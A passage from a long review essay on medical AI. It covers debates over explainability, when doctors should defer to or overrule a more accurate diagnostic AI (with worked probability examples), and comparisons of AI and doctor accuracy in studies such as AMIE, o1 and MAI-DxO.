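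Their last example is a friend of one author. Her cancer was gone after a gruelling course of chemotherapy, but her doctors told her that, according to an AI, another round would make a recurrence much less likely. They pressed her to accept, though they couldn't tell her how the AI was trained, which cancers it was best at, what information it used or when it was last tested. She would have learned from an institutional explanation whether the prediction was reliable for cancers like hers, but not whether the lower risk was worth another round of chemotherapy. That decision was hers to make, and the doctors could have left it to her without knowing anything more about the AI.

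Institutions also matter to Jocelyn Maclure's political argument for explainable AI. The argument draws on public reason, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which holds that people who exercise power over others must justify it with reasons those others could accept. Maclure concludes that organisations should have to explain any algorithmic decision that affects people's well-being, rights or opportunities. Maclure accepts that human thinking is opaque too, but courts, appeals and official reviews compensate for this by making people's reasons public, and Maclure sees nothing comparable for AI.

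Da Silva replies that medicine already has such institutions. Ethics boards approve the research on a new tool, trials measure its performance, and regulators review its safety. Public health systems may then assess its costs and benefits, and professional guidelines and negligence law govern how doctors use it. The same kinds of institution allow doctors to prescribe lithium. Da Silva therefore poses a dilemma for Maclure's side. If public reason requires an account of how a system works internally, it requires more than medicine has ever provided. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the system, regulators can give those reasons even when the system is opaque.

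This answers the question of whether regulators may allow an opaque AI, at least for the lower-risk tools that Da Silva mainly defends. It is less helpful to an individual who loses out. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque score to decide which of two patients gets its last intensive-care bed. The rejected patient can check her data and ask how reliable the score is for people like her, but she can't find out whether it counted something against her that it shouldn't have. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explainable AI when hospitals allocate scarce resources. A diagnosis is easier to contest, because a second opinion or a biopsy can show it is wrong without anyone examining the AI.

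### Explanations produced after the fact

Developers can also add a second program to explain the first one's answers. These "post-hoc" explanations approximate an opaque system's behavior from its inputs and outputs. One common method, SHAP, divides the difference between the prediction for a patient and the average prediction among the facts about the patient. Suppose the average risk of a heart attack is 10% and this patient's is 30%. SHAP might assign 12 of the 20 extra percentage points to his age, 6 to smoking, 5 to blood pressure and −3 to his regular exercise.

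*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarizes the case against post-hoc explanations before answering it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that these explanations must be partly wrong, because one that matched the original system completely would make that system unnecessary. Other critics call them rationalizations that give users a false sense of understanding. Holm warns that because a heat map marks an area without showing what is wrong there, doctors will tend to assume the problem is whatever they themselves find suspicious.

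Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Scientists often rely on models that are literally false. Holm gives the example of the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them. Similarly, a doctor who can predict how an AI's answer would change if the patient were older understands something useful about the AI, even if she doesn't know how it calculates the answer.

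This is a good reply to Rudin, whose argument shows only that the explanations simplify. But scientists trust the gas law because they have tested it and know when it fails. A doctor looking at a heat map usually can't tell whether it is a good approximation for this patient. Holm accepts that explanation methods don't yet meet the standard of tested scientific models.

Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people's explanations of their own judgements are often inaccurate and biased, yet medicine relies on them. That is a fair objection to holding AI to a higher standard. But the flaws in people's explanations don't make AI's post-hoc explanations any better at catching errors.

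These methods may be most valuable to developers. Amann and colleagues describe a system that identified high-risk patients from X-rays at New York's Mount Sinai hospital but did much worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognize the X-ray machine used for the hospital's intensive-care patients. An explanation showing that the system relied on traces of the machine in the images could have warned the developers before they tested it elsewhere. Developers can investigate such a warning with further tests, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient, often within minutes.

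But a strange explanation is not enough reason to abandon a system. Da Silva imagines a tool that performs well in many hospitals and populations, and whose recommendations lead to better health than the average doctor's. A SHAP analysis then produces an odd explanation of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate further but keep using the tool. That seems right, because the evidence that patients do better is much more direct than the evidence from an approximate explanation.

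### Reasons that the AI writes

Chan assumes that an opaque AI can't explain its own answers. Language models have made this less clear. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny discusses AMIE, an experimental Google system in which one part talks to the patient and the other works out a diagnosis and a plan. AMIE writes out the factors and options it considered and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. When it suspected the rare tumour pheochromocytoma, it cited a guideline from NICE, the body that sets standards for treatment in England.

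Zohny calls this "reasoning transparency" and argues that AMIE is in some ways more transparent than doctors. Much of a doctor's judgement is tacit, whereas AMIE's output always includes reasons, which are linked to guidelines and consistent from one visit to the next.

In a study with simulated patients, reviewers compared AMIE's plans with those of primary care doctors without knowing who had written them. They found that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, depending on the visit, compared with 75% to 81% of the doctors'. Asked which plan they would want for themselves or their family, they chose AMIE's in 42% of cases and the doctor's in 8%, and had no preference in the rest. These results show that AMIE's plans were good, but not that its explanations were, since a system could produce equally good plans without giving any reasons.

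The case for AMIE's transparency depends instead on what a reader can check. Zohny acknowledges that the written reasoning may leave out what actually produced the answer, so he gives more weight to the citations. A doctor can read the cited guideline and check whether AMIE's description of it is accurate and whether it applies to this patient, even if AMIE retrieved the guideline only after reaching its answer.

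Such reasons are useful for most purposes of explanation. A patient can ask what a term means or dispute a statement about her symptoms, and a doctor can learn a guideline she didn't know. The reasons also expose some errors, such as a misread test result or a misquoted source. But they don't expose an error caused by something the AI left out, and a guideline may be wrong for an unusual patient even if the AI quotes it correctly.

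### A doctor's case for a diagnosis the AI found

A doctor can also take the AI's diagnosis as a suggestion and look for evidence that supports it. Muralidharan and colleagues don't require the reasons a patient hears to match the AI's. They describe a program that generates explanations for another program's identifications of birds. An explanation may be that a bird is a western grebe because it has certain features, although nobody knows whether the other program used those features. If the bird has them and they are typical of grebes, they are still good reasons to call it a grebe.

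The same holds for a biopsy that finds cancer, whether a doctor or an AI suggested it. But most evidence is less decisive, and a doctor who has already been given a diagnosis may find support for it even if it is wrong.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of patients, and the doctor tries to build a case for each of its answers. If she succeeds for 95% of the right answers but also for 80% of the wrong ones, the chance that an answer is right after she has made a case for it is

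(0.90 × 0.95) ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.91

Her case has added almost nothing to the AI's record. Now suppose she is stricter and succeeds for 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones:

(0.90 × 0.90) ÷ (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20) ≈ 0.98

The value of the doctor's case for a diagnosis therefore depends mainly on how often she would have failed to make a case for a wrong one. She can improve her case by looking for findings that count against the diagnosis and arguing just as seriously for the alternatives. Hatherley and colleagues suggest requiring doctors to make their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing them several possible answers instead of one.

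An explanation can also be dishonest. Hatherley and colleagues imagine a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, when the real reason is that it would threaten the manager's own role. The lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the manager will do, since finding the money would not change the decision.

A doctor is in a similar position if she tells a patient that a scan and a blood test point to a certain disease but would keep the diagnosis even if both were normal, because she trusts the AI. Her stated reasons may be sound, but her actual reason is the AI's record, and the patient should know that. If she would give up the diagnosis once the tests no longer supported it, her stated reasons are her own, even though the AI suggested the disease first. In that case, she can meet her duty to the patient by giving sound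 reasons for the diagnosis and saying that the AI suggested it, even if she didn't reach it independently.

Sometimes the doctor won't find any such evidence, as with the woman whose mammogram looked normal to her. The doctor can still honestly explain that she is recalling the woman because about one in seven women the system flags has cancer, and a doctor's normal reading may not lower that chance enough to make more tests unnecessary. The woman can understand this reason, ask whether it applies to women like her, and decline the tests, but she can't learn what in the image led the system to flag it.

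### Where the debate stands

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 publications, found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable and no trend towards either side. Many opponents of requiring explainability follow London, while many supporters follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed it as a fifth principle of medical ethics, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

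The reviewers mostly side with the opponents. They argue that requiring explainability can never raise the best achievable accuracy, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, and the best algorithm in a subset can't be better than the best in the whole set. This is correct, but hospitals have to choose among existing systems. Rudin argues that simpler systems can be just as accurate in practice and more reliable in new settings. If so, requiring explainability may not reduce accuracy in a particular case.

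They also compare opaque AI with two kinds of diagnosis that doctors already make. A disease is idiopathic if nobody knows its cause, and doctors reach a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment in both situations, so the reviewers see a double standard. But a doctor can usually say why she thinks a patient has an idiopathic disease, even without knowing the cause. For a diagnosis of exclusion, she can list what she ruled out and how. These examples show that patients can do without an explanation of the disease, but not that they can do without reasons for the diagnosis.

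The reviewers are on firmer ground when they object that many supporters of explainability treat using an opaque AI as if it meant letting the AI decide alone. A doctor can combine its answer with other evidence and with several of the substitutes, which serve different purposes. For a diagnosis, they compare as follows:

| Substitute | Consent | Catching errors | Contesting | Learning | Respect |
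|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Largely, if it covers similar patients | Shows how common errors are, not which answers are wrong | Only whether the record applies to this patient | No | Partly, if the doctor admits what nobody knows |
| Institutional explanation | Largely | Reveals faults that affect groups of patients, rarely a single error | The use of the system, but hardly a single answer | About the system, not the disease | Partly |
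| Post-hoc explanation | A little | Sometimes, and more for developers than doctors | Gives a claim to dispute, but perhaps the wrong one | Suggests ideas to test | Only if the doctor calls it an approximation |
| Reasons the AI writes | Yes, if they are correct | Reveals misread facts and misquoted sources, but not hidden influences | Yes | Yes, if the doctor checks them | Partly, if the patient knows that an AI wrote them |
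| Doctor's own case for the AI's answer | Yes | Yes, if she would rarely find a case for a wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she is honest about the AI's part |

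## When a doctor should defer to a more accurate AI

A doctor who can honestly explain why she relies on an AI still has to decide what to do when she thinks it is wrong. *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) found that 687 of 833 students agreed that when a doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about a treatment, the doctor's judgement should prevail. Only 70 agreed that the algorithm's should.

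### The obligation to follow a better source

Bjerring and Busch argue the opposite in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. In their view, a doctor who knows of a source more knowledgeable, accurate and reliable than she is should treat it as an expert and bring her verdict into line with it. For example, a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt an expert's reading. If an AI outperforms the expert in every respect in which the expert outperforms the general practitioner, the expert should defer to the AI for the same reason. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on AI for detecting melanoma, also suggests that clinicians who regard an AI as an "expert guide" can hardly justify ignoring its advice.

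A doctor's obligation to defer depends on more than the AI's accuracy. Bjerring and Busch assume a future AI that also has more information than the doctor. They cite a 2018 study of eye scans in which an AI made fewer errors than the two best specialists, but the gap between AI and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians could also see patients' histories and notes. The obligation therefore holds only if other things are equal, and Bjerring and Busch allow that a doctor might be excused if she has practical know-how that nobody can encode in an AI, or if patients have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

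They also think that the obligation conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. A doctor who adopts an AI's conclusion that nobody can explain has less to share. For diagnosis, though, the conflict is milder than they suggest, because the doctor can accept the AI's answer about a tumour and still discuss with the patient what to do about it.

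### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a doctor and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, such as whether a lump is malignant. The doctor is right in 75% of cases and the AI in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is just as likely to be wrong whether the doctor is right or wrong. They are both right about 675 patients and both wrong about 25. They disagree about the other 300, and the AI is right about 225 of these and the doctor about 75.

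| What the doctor does when they disagree | Disagreements settled correctly | Total correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the AI | 225 | 900 |
| Overrules it in 100 cases and is right in 60 | 245 | 920 |
| Overrules it in 100 cases and is right in 40 | 205 | 880 |
| Overrules it in 100 cases chosen at random | 175 | 850 |
| Always overrules it | 75 | 750 |

If she overrules the AI n times and is right in a share q of those cases, she gains nq correct answers and loses n(1 − q). The total is

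900 + nq − n(1 − q) = 900 + n(2q − 1)

This is more than 900 only if q is greater than one half, so overruling the AI helps only where the doctor is right more than half the time. That is demanding, because she is right in just a quarter of all their disagreements. She can meet the condition even if the AI is more accurate overall, but she has to recognize the cases where she is better. If she always did, the total would be 975.

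The threshold of one half applies to yes-or-no questions, where either the doctor or the AI must be right when they disagree. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, both can be wrong, and overruling the AI helps if the doctor is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrules it.

The threshold also changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a needless test, overruling the AI's all-clear is worthwhile when the doctor is right more than 10% of the time, but overruling its cancer flag is worthwhile only when she is right more than 90% of the time. The specialists in Warren and colleagues' mammography study were right about 96% of the flags they overruled. That is enough if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a needless recall, but not if it is thirty times.

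A doctor might use her confidence to decide when to overrule the AI. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the ethics of algorithmic decision-making in healthcare*, consider a dermatologist and an AI that classify a patient's skin differently with similar confidence. According to Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Grote and Berens find it reasonable to defer, because the AI has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But Grote and Berens also warn that a doctor cannot easily judge how reliable an opaque answer is, and that this uncertainty encourages overcautious decisions, which can make diagnosis worse.

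When a dermatologist and an AI disagree with equal confidence, the choice between them should depend on how often each is right when that confident. Suppose both are 90% sure. If the AI is right in 90% of such cases but the dermatologist in only 75%, and their errors are independent, the AI is right in three out of four disagreements. If both are right in 90%, the odds are even. HealthExec, a trade publication, reports on a skin-cancer study whose researchers advised experts to ignore the AI if they were highly confident in their first diagnosis. This advice is good only while confident experts outperform the AI on those same cases, so hospitals would have to recheck it with each new system.

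### When doctor and AI make the same mistakes

In practice, the doctor's and the AI's errors are rarely independent. A blurred image or an unusual form of a disease can mislead both, and an AI that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes. Deference seems reasonable to Grote and Berens because the AI learned from experts, but that is also a reason to expect shared errors. The table keeps the doctor's accuracy at 75% and the AI's at 90%, and changes only how many patients both get wrong.

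| Per 1,000 patients | No shared errors | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0 | 25 | 80 |
| Disagreements | 350 | 300 | 190 |
| AI right when they disagree | 250 | 225 | 170 |
| Doctor right when they disagree | 100 (29%) | 75 (25%) | 20 (11%) |
| Both right when they agree | 650 of 650 (100%) | 675 of 700 (96%) | 730 of 810 (90%) |
| Total if she overrules only when right | 1,000 | 975 | 920 |

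The more errors a doctor and an AI share, the less often the doctor is right when she disagrees with it, and the less she can add even if she judges perfectly when to overrule it. If they share most errors, an answer they agree on is also hardly more likely to be right than the AI's answer alone. Pozzi and colleagues warn of "false confirmation", in which a doctor becomes surer of a wrong diagnosis because the AI has made the same mistake.

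If errors are independent, however, the doctor's disagreement is useful even though she is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose a reliable test can settle the diagnosis. Testing the 300 patients they disagree about would correct 75 of the AI's errors, while testing 300 patients chosen at random would correct only about 30. If errors are mostly shared, testing the 190 patients they disagree about would correct 20, barely better than choosing at random.

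### Information that the AI lacks

The strongest reason to overrule a more accurate system is knowing something relevant that it does not take into account. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the prediction, however good the formula's record is, because the formula did not include the broken leg, the break is certain, and a broken leg almost always keeps people at home.

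The earlier sepsis example could be a medical case of this kind if the triage system had no record that the patient was taking beta-blockers. The system's accuracy on other patients would not have been a good reply to a doctor who objected that the pulse was misleading, because few of those patients would have been taking a drug that hid the warning sign.

But in a 1989 review with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula found too many exceptions. One reason is that every patient is unusual in some way, and a doctor can easily imagine how the unusual fact might matter. Most such facts affect the outcome much less than a broken leg does, and the AI may have already accounted for them indirectly, through something else in the patient's record. A doctor is also more likely to remember the time she saved a patient by overruling the AI than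 the times when overruling it made no difference.

Even a doctor who catches most real exceptions can do worse than the AI if she mistakes a small share of ordinary patients for exceptions. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a real "broken leg" that makes the AI's answer wrong, and the doctor notices 9 of them. Among the other 990, the AI is right about 90% of the time, but she wrongly sees an exception in 50. By overruling the AI, she corrects its answers for the 9 real exceptions and 5 other patients but replaces 45 right answers with wrong ones, so the number of right answers falls by 31. To do better than the AI alone, she could mistake no more than 11 of the 990 ordinary patients for exceptions.

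### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) compares two ways to use a more reliable source. Under the "preemption" view, a doctor replaces her own reasons with the AI's answer. Under the "total evidence" view, which Lange defends, she weighs the AI's answer together with her own reasons.

The argument for preemption is that if the AI is right more often than the doctor, any compromise between their views moves her away from the more reliable one. Lange replies that no AI is infallible or accounts for everything, and that its good record may lead doctors to assume its diagnosis already reflects their reasons. If the diagnosis comes without reasons, a doctor who drops her own no longer understands why she believes it.

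If the doctor in the example can't tell when she is right and the AI is wrong, she should follow the AI whenever they disagree, as preemption requires. But she should be more confident in a diagnosis when they agree, because the AI is right in 96% of those cases and only 75% of the others. Weighing her own judgement can therefore improve a patient's care even if it never changes the diagnosis, since her confidence may determine whether she orders another test or starts a dangerous treatment.

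The doctor also has to weigh the two opinions correctly. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes one possible method, adding the doctor's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling them, which is the same as averaging. If the AI puts the chance of cancer at 90% and the doctor at 75%, the average is 82.5%. But two independent sources that agree should make cancer more likely than either does alone, as they did in the example. Averaging also gives a less accurate doctor as much influence as the AI. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners on average gave equal weight to their own judgement and to a cancer-risk calculator.

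Lange's practical rule is simpler than weighing every case. The doctor defers by default but reconsiders in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which researchers have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- The doctor has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

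A doctor who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 90% of the time are not comparably reliable, so under this rule the doctor's disagreement alone is not enough. A broken leg is enough, because the AI did not consider it. Lange suggests that the doctor can then give the AI the missing information and ask again, so she doesn't have to estimate its effect herself.

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny that an AI is the kind of authority doctors could defer to. They draw on Popowicz's view, in *Doctor Knows Best* (2021), that doctors have authority because they know how to use a good method of inquiry and can therefore tell patients what counts as a good reason. They argue that medicine's method looks for causes, while machine learning finds correlations. London points out that doctors don't know why lithium works, but Kerasidou and Kerasidou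 reply that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps in its knowledge instead of accepting them. They conclude that AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice.

The difference between causes and correlations matters a great deal for treatment, as the pneumonia algorithm's advice about asthma showed. A diagnosis, however, can rest on a sign that does not cause the disease, such as the bull's-eye rash, which is excellent evidence of Lyme disease.

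Kerasidou and Kerasidou also hold that someone who accepts a thing merely because it works is making a practical choice and has no reason to think it true. But a diagnostic system that works is one that gives true answers, so its record is a reason to believe them. Doctors already believe many laboratory results over their own impressions, without regarding the machine as an authority.

### Asking a second doctor

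Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, expect AI to match or outperform the average doctor, but they don't want its track record to settle its disagreements with doctors. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other. An AI, they argue, does not respond to reasons, so a doctor can't resolve a disagreement with it, but she can't responsibly ignore the disagreement either. They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which the doctor makes her own diagnosis first. If the AI agrees, she needs to do nothing more, but if it contradicts her, she must ask another doctor.

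Language models have weakened the premise that AI cannot answer objections or revise a diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel, though, are mainly concerned with responsibility. They imagine a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with the doctor and dies before the two can discuss it. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. But she could answer for her own decision to rely on him, and it is hard to see why ignoring the best available opinion would be more responsible.

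The rule may not improve accuracy either. In the example, a second doctor who is right in 75% of the 300 disagreements gets 225 of them right, the same as the AI alone. The number of correct diagnoses therefore stays at 900, despite 300 extra consultations. If the second doctor tends to make the same mistakes as the first and is right in only 60% of the disagreements, the total falls to 855. A specialist who is right in 85% would raise it to 930. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore choose second readers by how well they do on cases where the doctor and AI disagree, which may be unusually hard.

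Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule gives up some of AI's speed and does not relieve a shortage of experts. Where no doctor is available, they think the need for a diagnosis outweighs their worry about responsibility. The rule also does not cover the 25 patients for whom the doctor and AI agree on a wrong diagnosis.

Another possibility is to let the patient choose. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), which is mainly about when failing to follow an AI could make a doctor legally liable, objects that patients can't reasonably choose between the doctor and the AI if they can't assess either.

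### Disagreements about more than the diagnosis

Pozzi and colleagues think that rules for deferring to an AI, overruling it or asking a second doctor all oversimplify, because disagreements have different causes. They describe a hypothetical 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. Guidelines don't settle the question. An untreated embolism can kill, but a small one may not need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

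Dr Parker may have evidence that PE-TER lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and she has heard about earlier bad experiences with blood thinners. But even with the same evidence, she and the AI could weigh the earlier bleeding differently or accept different levels of risk. Both recommendations are cautious, since one guards against the clot and the other against a bleed. The patient may also care about something that neither has considered. Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject any standard procedure for handling such disagreements. A doctor could look for more evidence, repeat a test, refer the patient to a specialist or choose something in between, such as a shorter course of blood thinners. But a second opinion might only delay urgent treatment or add a third recommendation.

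When a doctor disagrees with an AI's recommendation, the way to settle it often depends on what the disagreement is about. If the AI lacks evidence, someone can supply it. If the question is how much an earlier bleed raises the risk of another, the outcomes of similar patients are the best guide, and a more accurate AI's estimate deserves more weight than the doctor's. If the question is whether the patient would rather risk a clot or a bleed, the patient should decide. A compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners, is not necessarily safer, because it could cause a bleed and still fail to prevent the next clot.

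The case is also of little use for deciding when to defer on a diagnosis, because Dr Parker and PE-TER agree that the patient has an embolism, and PE-TER's recommendations are only about as good as those of human clinicians. Pozzi and colleagues also think many claims of AI's superiority are inflated, but a doctor still needs to know what to do if an AI really is better.

### Whether the doctor has to reach her own diagnosis first

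A doctor can check some of the conditions for relying on an AI without making a diagnosis. She can notice that an image is blurred, that somebody entered the wrong blood pressure, or that the patient is a child and researchers validated the system only on adults. A nurse or another program could often do the same. Recognizing a "broken leg" case, in which the AI is missing a fact that matters, takes more medical knowledge because the doctor has to understand why the fact matters, but she still doesn't need to have diagnosed the patient.

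To weigh her own opinion against the AI's, however, she must form one, and she should do so before she sees the AI's answer. Otherwise, she may agree only because of what the AI told her, and her agreement would no longer raise the chance that the answer is right from 90% to 96%. She could write down her leading candidates and how likely she thinks each one is, without reaching a complete diagnosis.

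This takes time with every patient but helps only some of them. Another benefit, according to Lange, is that doctors who keep using their own reasoning are less likely to lose their skills. But if the only aim is to catch the AI's errors, a second AI might do it better. Suppose the second AI is also right in 90% of cases and its errors are independent of the first one's. The two would disagree about 180 patients, and these would include 90 of the first AI's 100 errors. The doctor's 300 disagreements with the first AI include only 75 of them.

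But two AI systems that learned from similar data may make many of the same mistakes. If each makes 100 errors and they share 80, the second AI can catch only 20 of the first one's errors, and the less accurate doctor is the better check. Hospitals can find out whether a doctor or a second AI is the better check on their own systems by having doctors and both AIs read the same past cases separately and counting the errors they share.

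## How AI and doctors compare on diagnostic accuracy

The earlier calculations about deference assumed a doctor who diagnoses 75% of patients correctly and an AI that diagnoses 90% correctly. In real tests, the gap has sometimes been about that size and sometimes much larger or smaller, depending on the patients, the doctors and what counted as a correct diagnosis.

Simple formulas were beating experts long before language models existed. In 1954 Paul Meehl, the psychologist behind the broken-leg example, reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as a patient's response to treatment. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies of health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were clearly better in only 6%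 to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis. The formulas were also more accurate than experienced clinicians.

A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a person may weigh them differently from day to day. But somebody had to choose the question each formula would answer and collect the facts. Working out which of thousands of diseases a patient has is much more open-ended. Researchers have tested computers on difficult written cases since the 1950s, but the older programs did so poorly that there was little reason to compare them with doctors.

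### The main comparisons

Several studies have tested language models on diagnosis. Tu and colleagues, in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), hired actors to play patients and chat by text with a primary care doctor or with AMIE, Google's experimental system. Saab and colleagues repeated the test in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), adding skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents. Ferber and colleagues simulated an emergency department from hospital records. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues included 76 real emergency patients among their cases in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2026). Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on published diagnostic puzzles and later on emergency patients. The table shows the results, several of them taken from the compilation in *Toward a test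 of medical AI superintelligence* (2026).

| Cases | Doctors | AI | What counted as right | Doctors' score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 159 text chats with actors | 20 in primary care | AMIE, built on PaLM 2 | Among the first three diagnoses | 76% | 90% |
| 105 text chats with actors, plus images and documents | 19 in primary care | AMIE, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash | Among the first three diagnoses | 68% | 80% |
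| 311 simulated emergency visits | 10 from three specialties | GPT-4o and o1-preview | The diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |
| 76 real emergency patients, on arrival | 2 senior doctors | o1 | Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 55.3% and 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Published puzzles (2025) | 21 generalists without reference materials | MAI-DxO with o3 | Final diagnosis | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| Published puzzles (2026) | Generalists with reference materials | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | Final diagnosis | 36.1% | 83.2% |
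| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital (2026) | Generalists | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | Final diagnosis | 46.8% | 80.3% |

Goh and colleagues and McDuff and colleagues, who also tested doctors working with an AI, likewise found that AI alone outperformed unaided doctors.

The doctors' scores vary much more than the AI's. Ferber and colleagues' study and Microsoft's 2026 study both took their emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymous hospital records, yet doctors scored 78% in one study and 47% in the other. The studies used different patients and doctors, and Ferber and colleagues' patients had only eight different diagnoses. Doctors' scores in such tests are therefore poor estimates of how often doctors are right in a clinic. The tests are better evidence of whether doctors or AI are more accurate under the same conditions, provided those conditions don't favour one side.

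### What text chats leave out

Chats with actors are useful for testing diagnostic accuracy because the researchers know which disease each patient is supposed to have. In Tu and colleagues' study, the AI system AMIE ranked the correct disease first in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for the doctors.

But text chat suits a language model like AMIE better than a doctor. The primary care doctors weren't used to consulting this way, and they couldn't hear a breathless voice, see a patient wince or press on a painful belly. Tu and colleagues warn that their study doesn't represent usual practice, even in telemedicine. Adding images and documents made the consultations less artificial, and AMIE kept most of its lead, but the doctors still couldn't examine anyone.

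Liévin and colleagues used actors playing patients to test how well AMIE manages a disease over several visits. They found that 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans.

### Emergency patients

In Ferber and colleagues' simulation, the AI could question a simulated patient, order examinations and look up results. It requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, while the doctors requested 38.3%, so it may have been right more often partly because it gathered more evidence. However, the simulated patient's answers came from the discharge summary, which doctors write after making a diagnosis, so they may have contained clearer clues than a frightened and confused patient would give.

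Brodeur and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by using the hospital's unedited records. OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors listed possible diagnoses for each of the 76 patients, using the same text available at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other doctors scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could almost never tell whether a list came from o1 or a doctor.

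| Patients out of 76 with the exact or a very close diagnosis on the list | On arrival | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 | 55 | 62 |
| First doctor | 42 | 47 | 60 |
| Second doctor | 38 | 40 | 53 |

The AI's lead over the better doctor fell from nine patients to two as more information came in, and the differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. The scoring was also imprecise, since the two scorers gave the same mark in only 54% of their ratings.

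The two doctors in this test were not treating the patients. They read the same text as the AI and could not see or hear the patients themselves. The result therefore shows that o1 gave better second opinions from the notes than these two doctors did, but it does not show that o1 would have outperformed the treating doctor. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who needs a bed, and that these decisions may not depend on naming the disease.

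In another of their experiments, o1-preview had a median score of 97% on six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, while doctors with their usual resources had 74%. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain. The researchers' statistical model put it at 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 41. In a separate experiment, the AI named a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than doctors named. This result may matter more to patients than overall accuracy if missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a panic attack.

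The largest gap, 89% to 34%, was on five cases about managing patients. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter responding to the study, argues that this gap doesn't clearly show that the AI was better, because scoring schemes that award points for each relevant item can favour longer answers.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared the AI's estimates of the probability of disease, before and after a test, with those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians' estimates varied much more widely than the AI's. In a case of suspected heart disease, the AI's estimate after the test was also much closer to the reference probability. Applying the treatment threshold requires this kind of estimate. If a patient's estimated chance of disease depends on which clinician she sees, she may get the wrong treatment even if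 clinicians' estimates are right on average.

### Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases in which an expert reasons towards a diagnosis before readers learn the answer. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 of these cases in full. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and included it somewhere in its list in 78%.

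Doctors don't receive all the facts at once, so *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the whole case file and reveals only what each question or test would have shown. If the file has no result for a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

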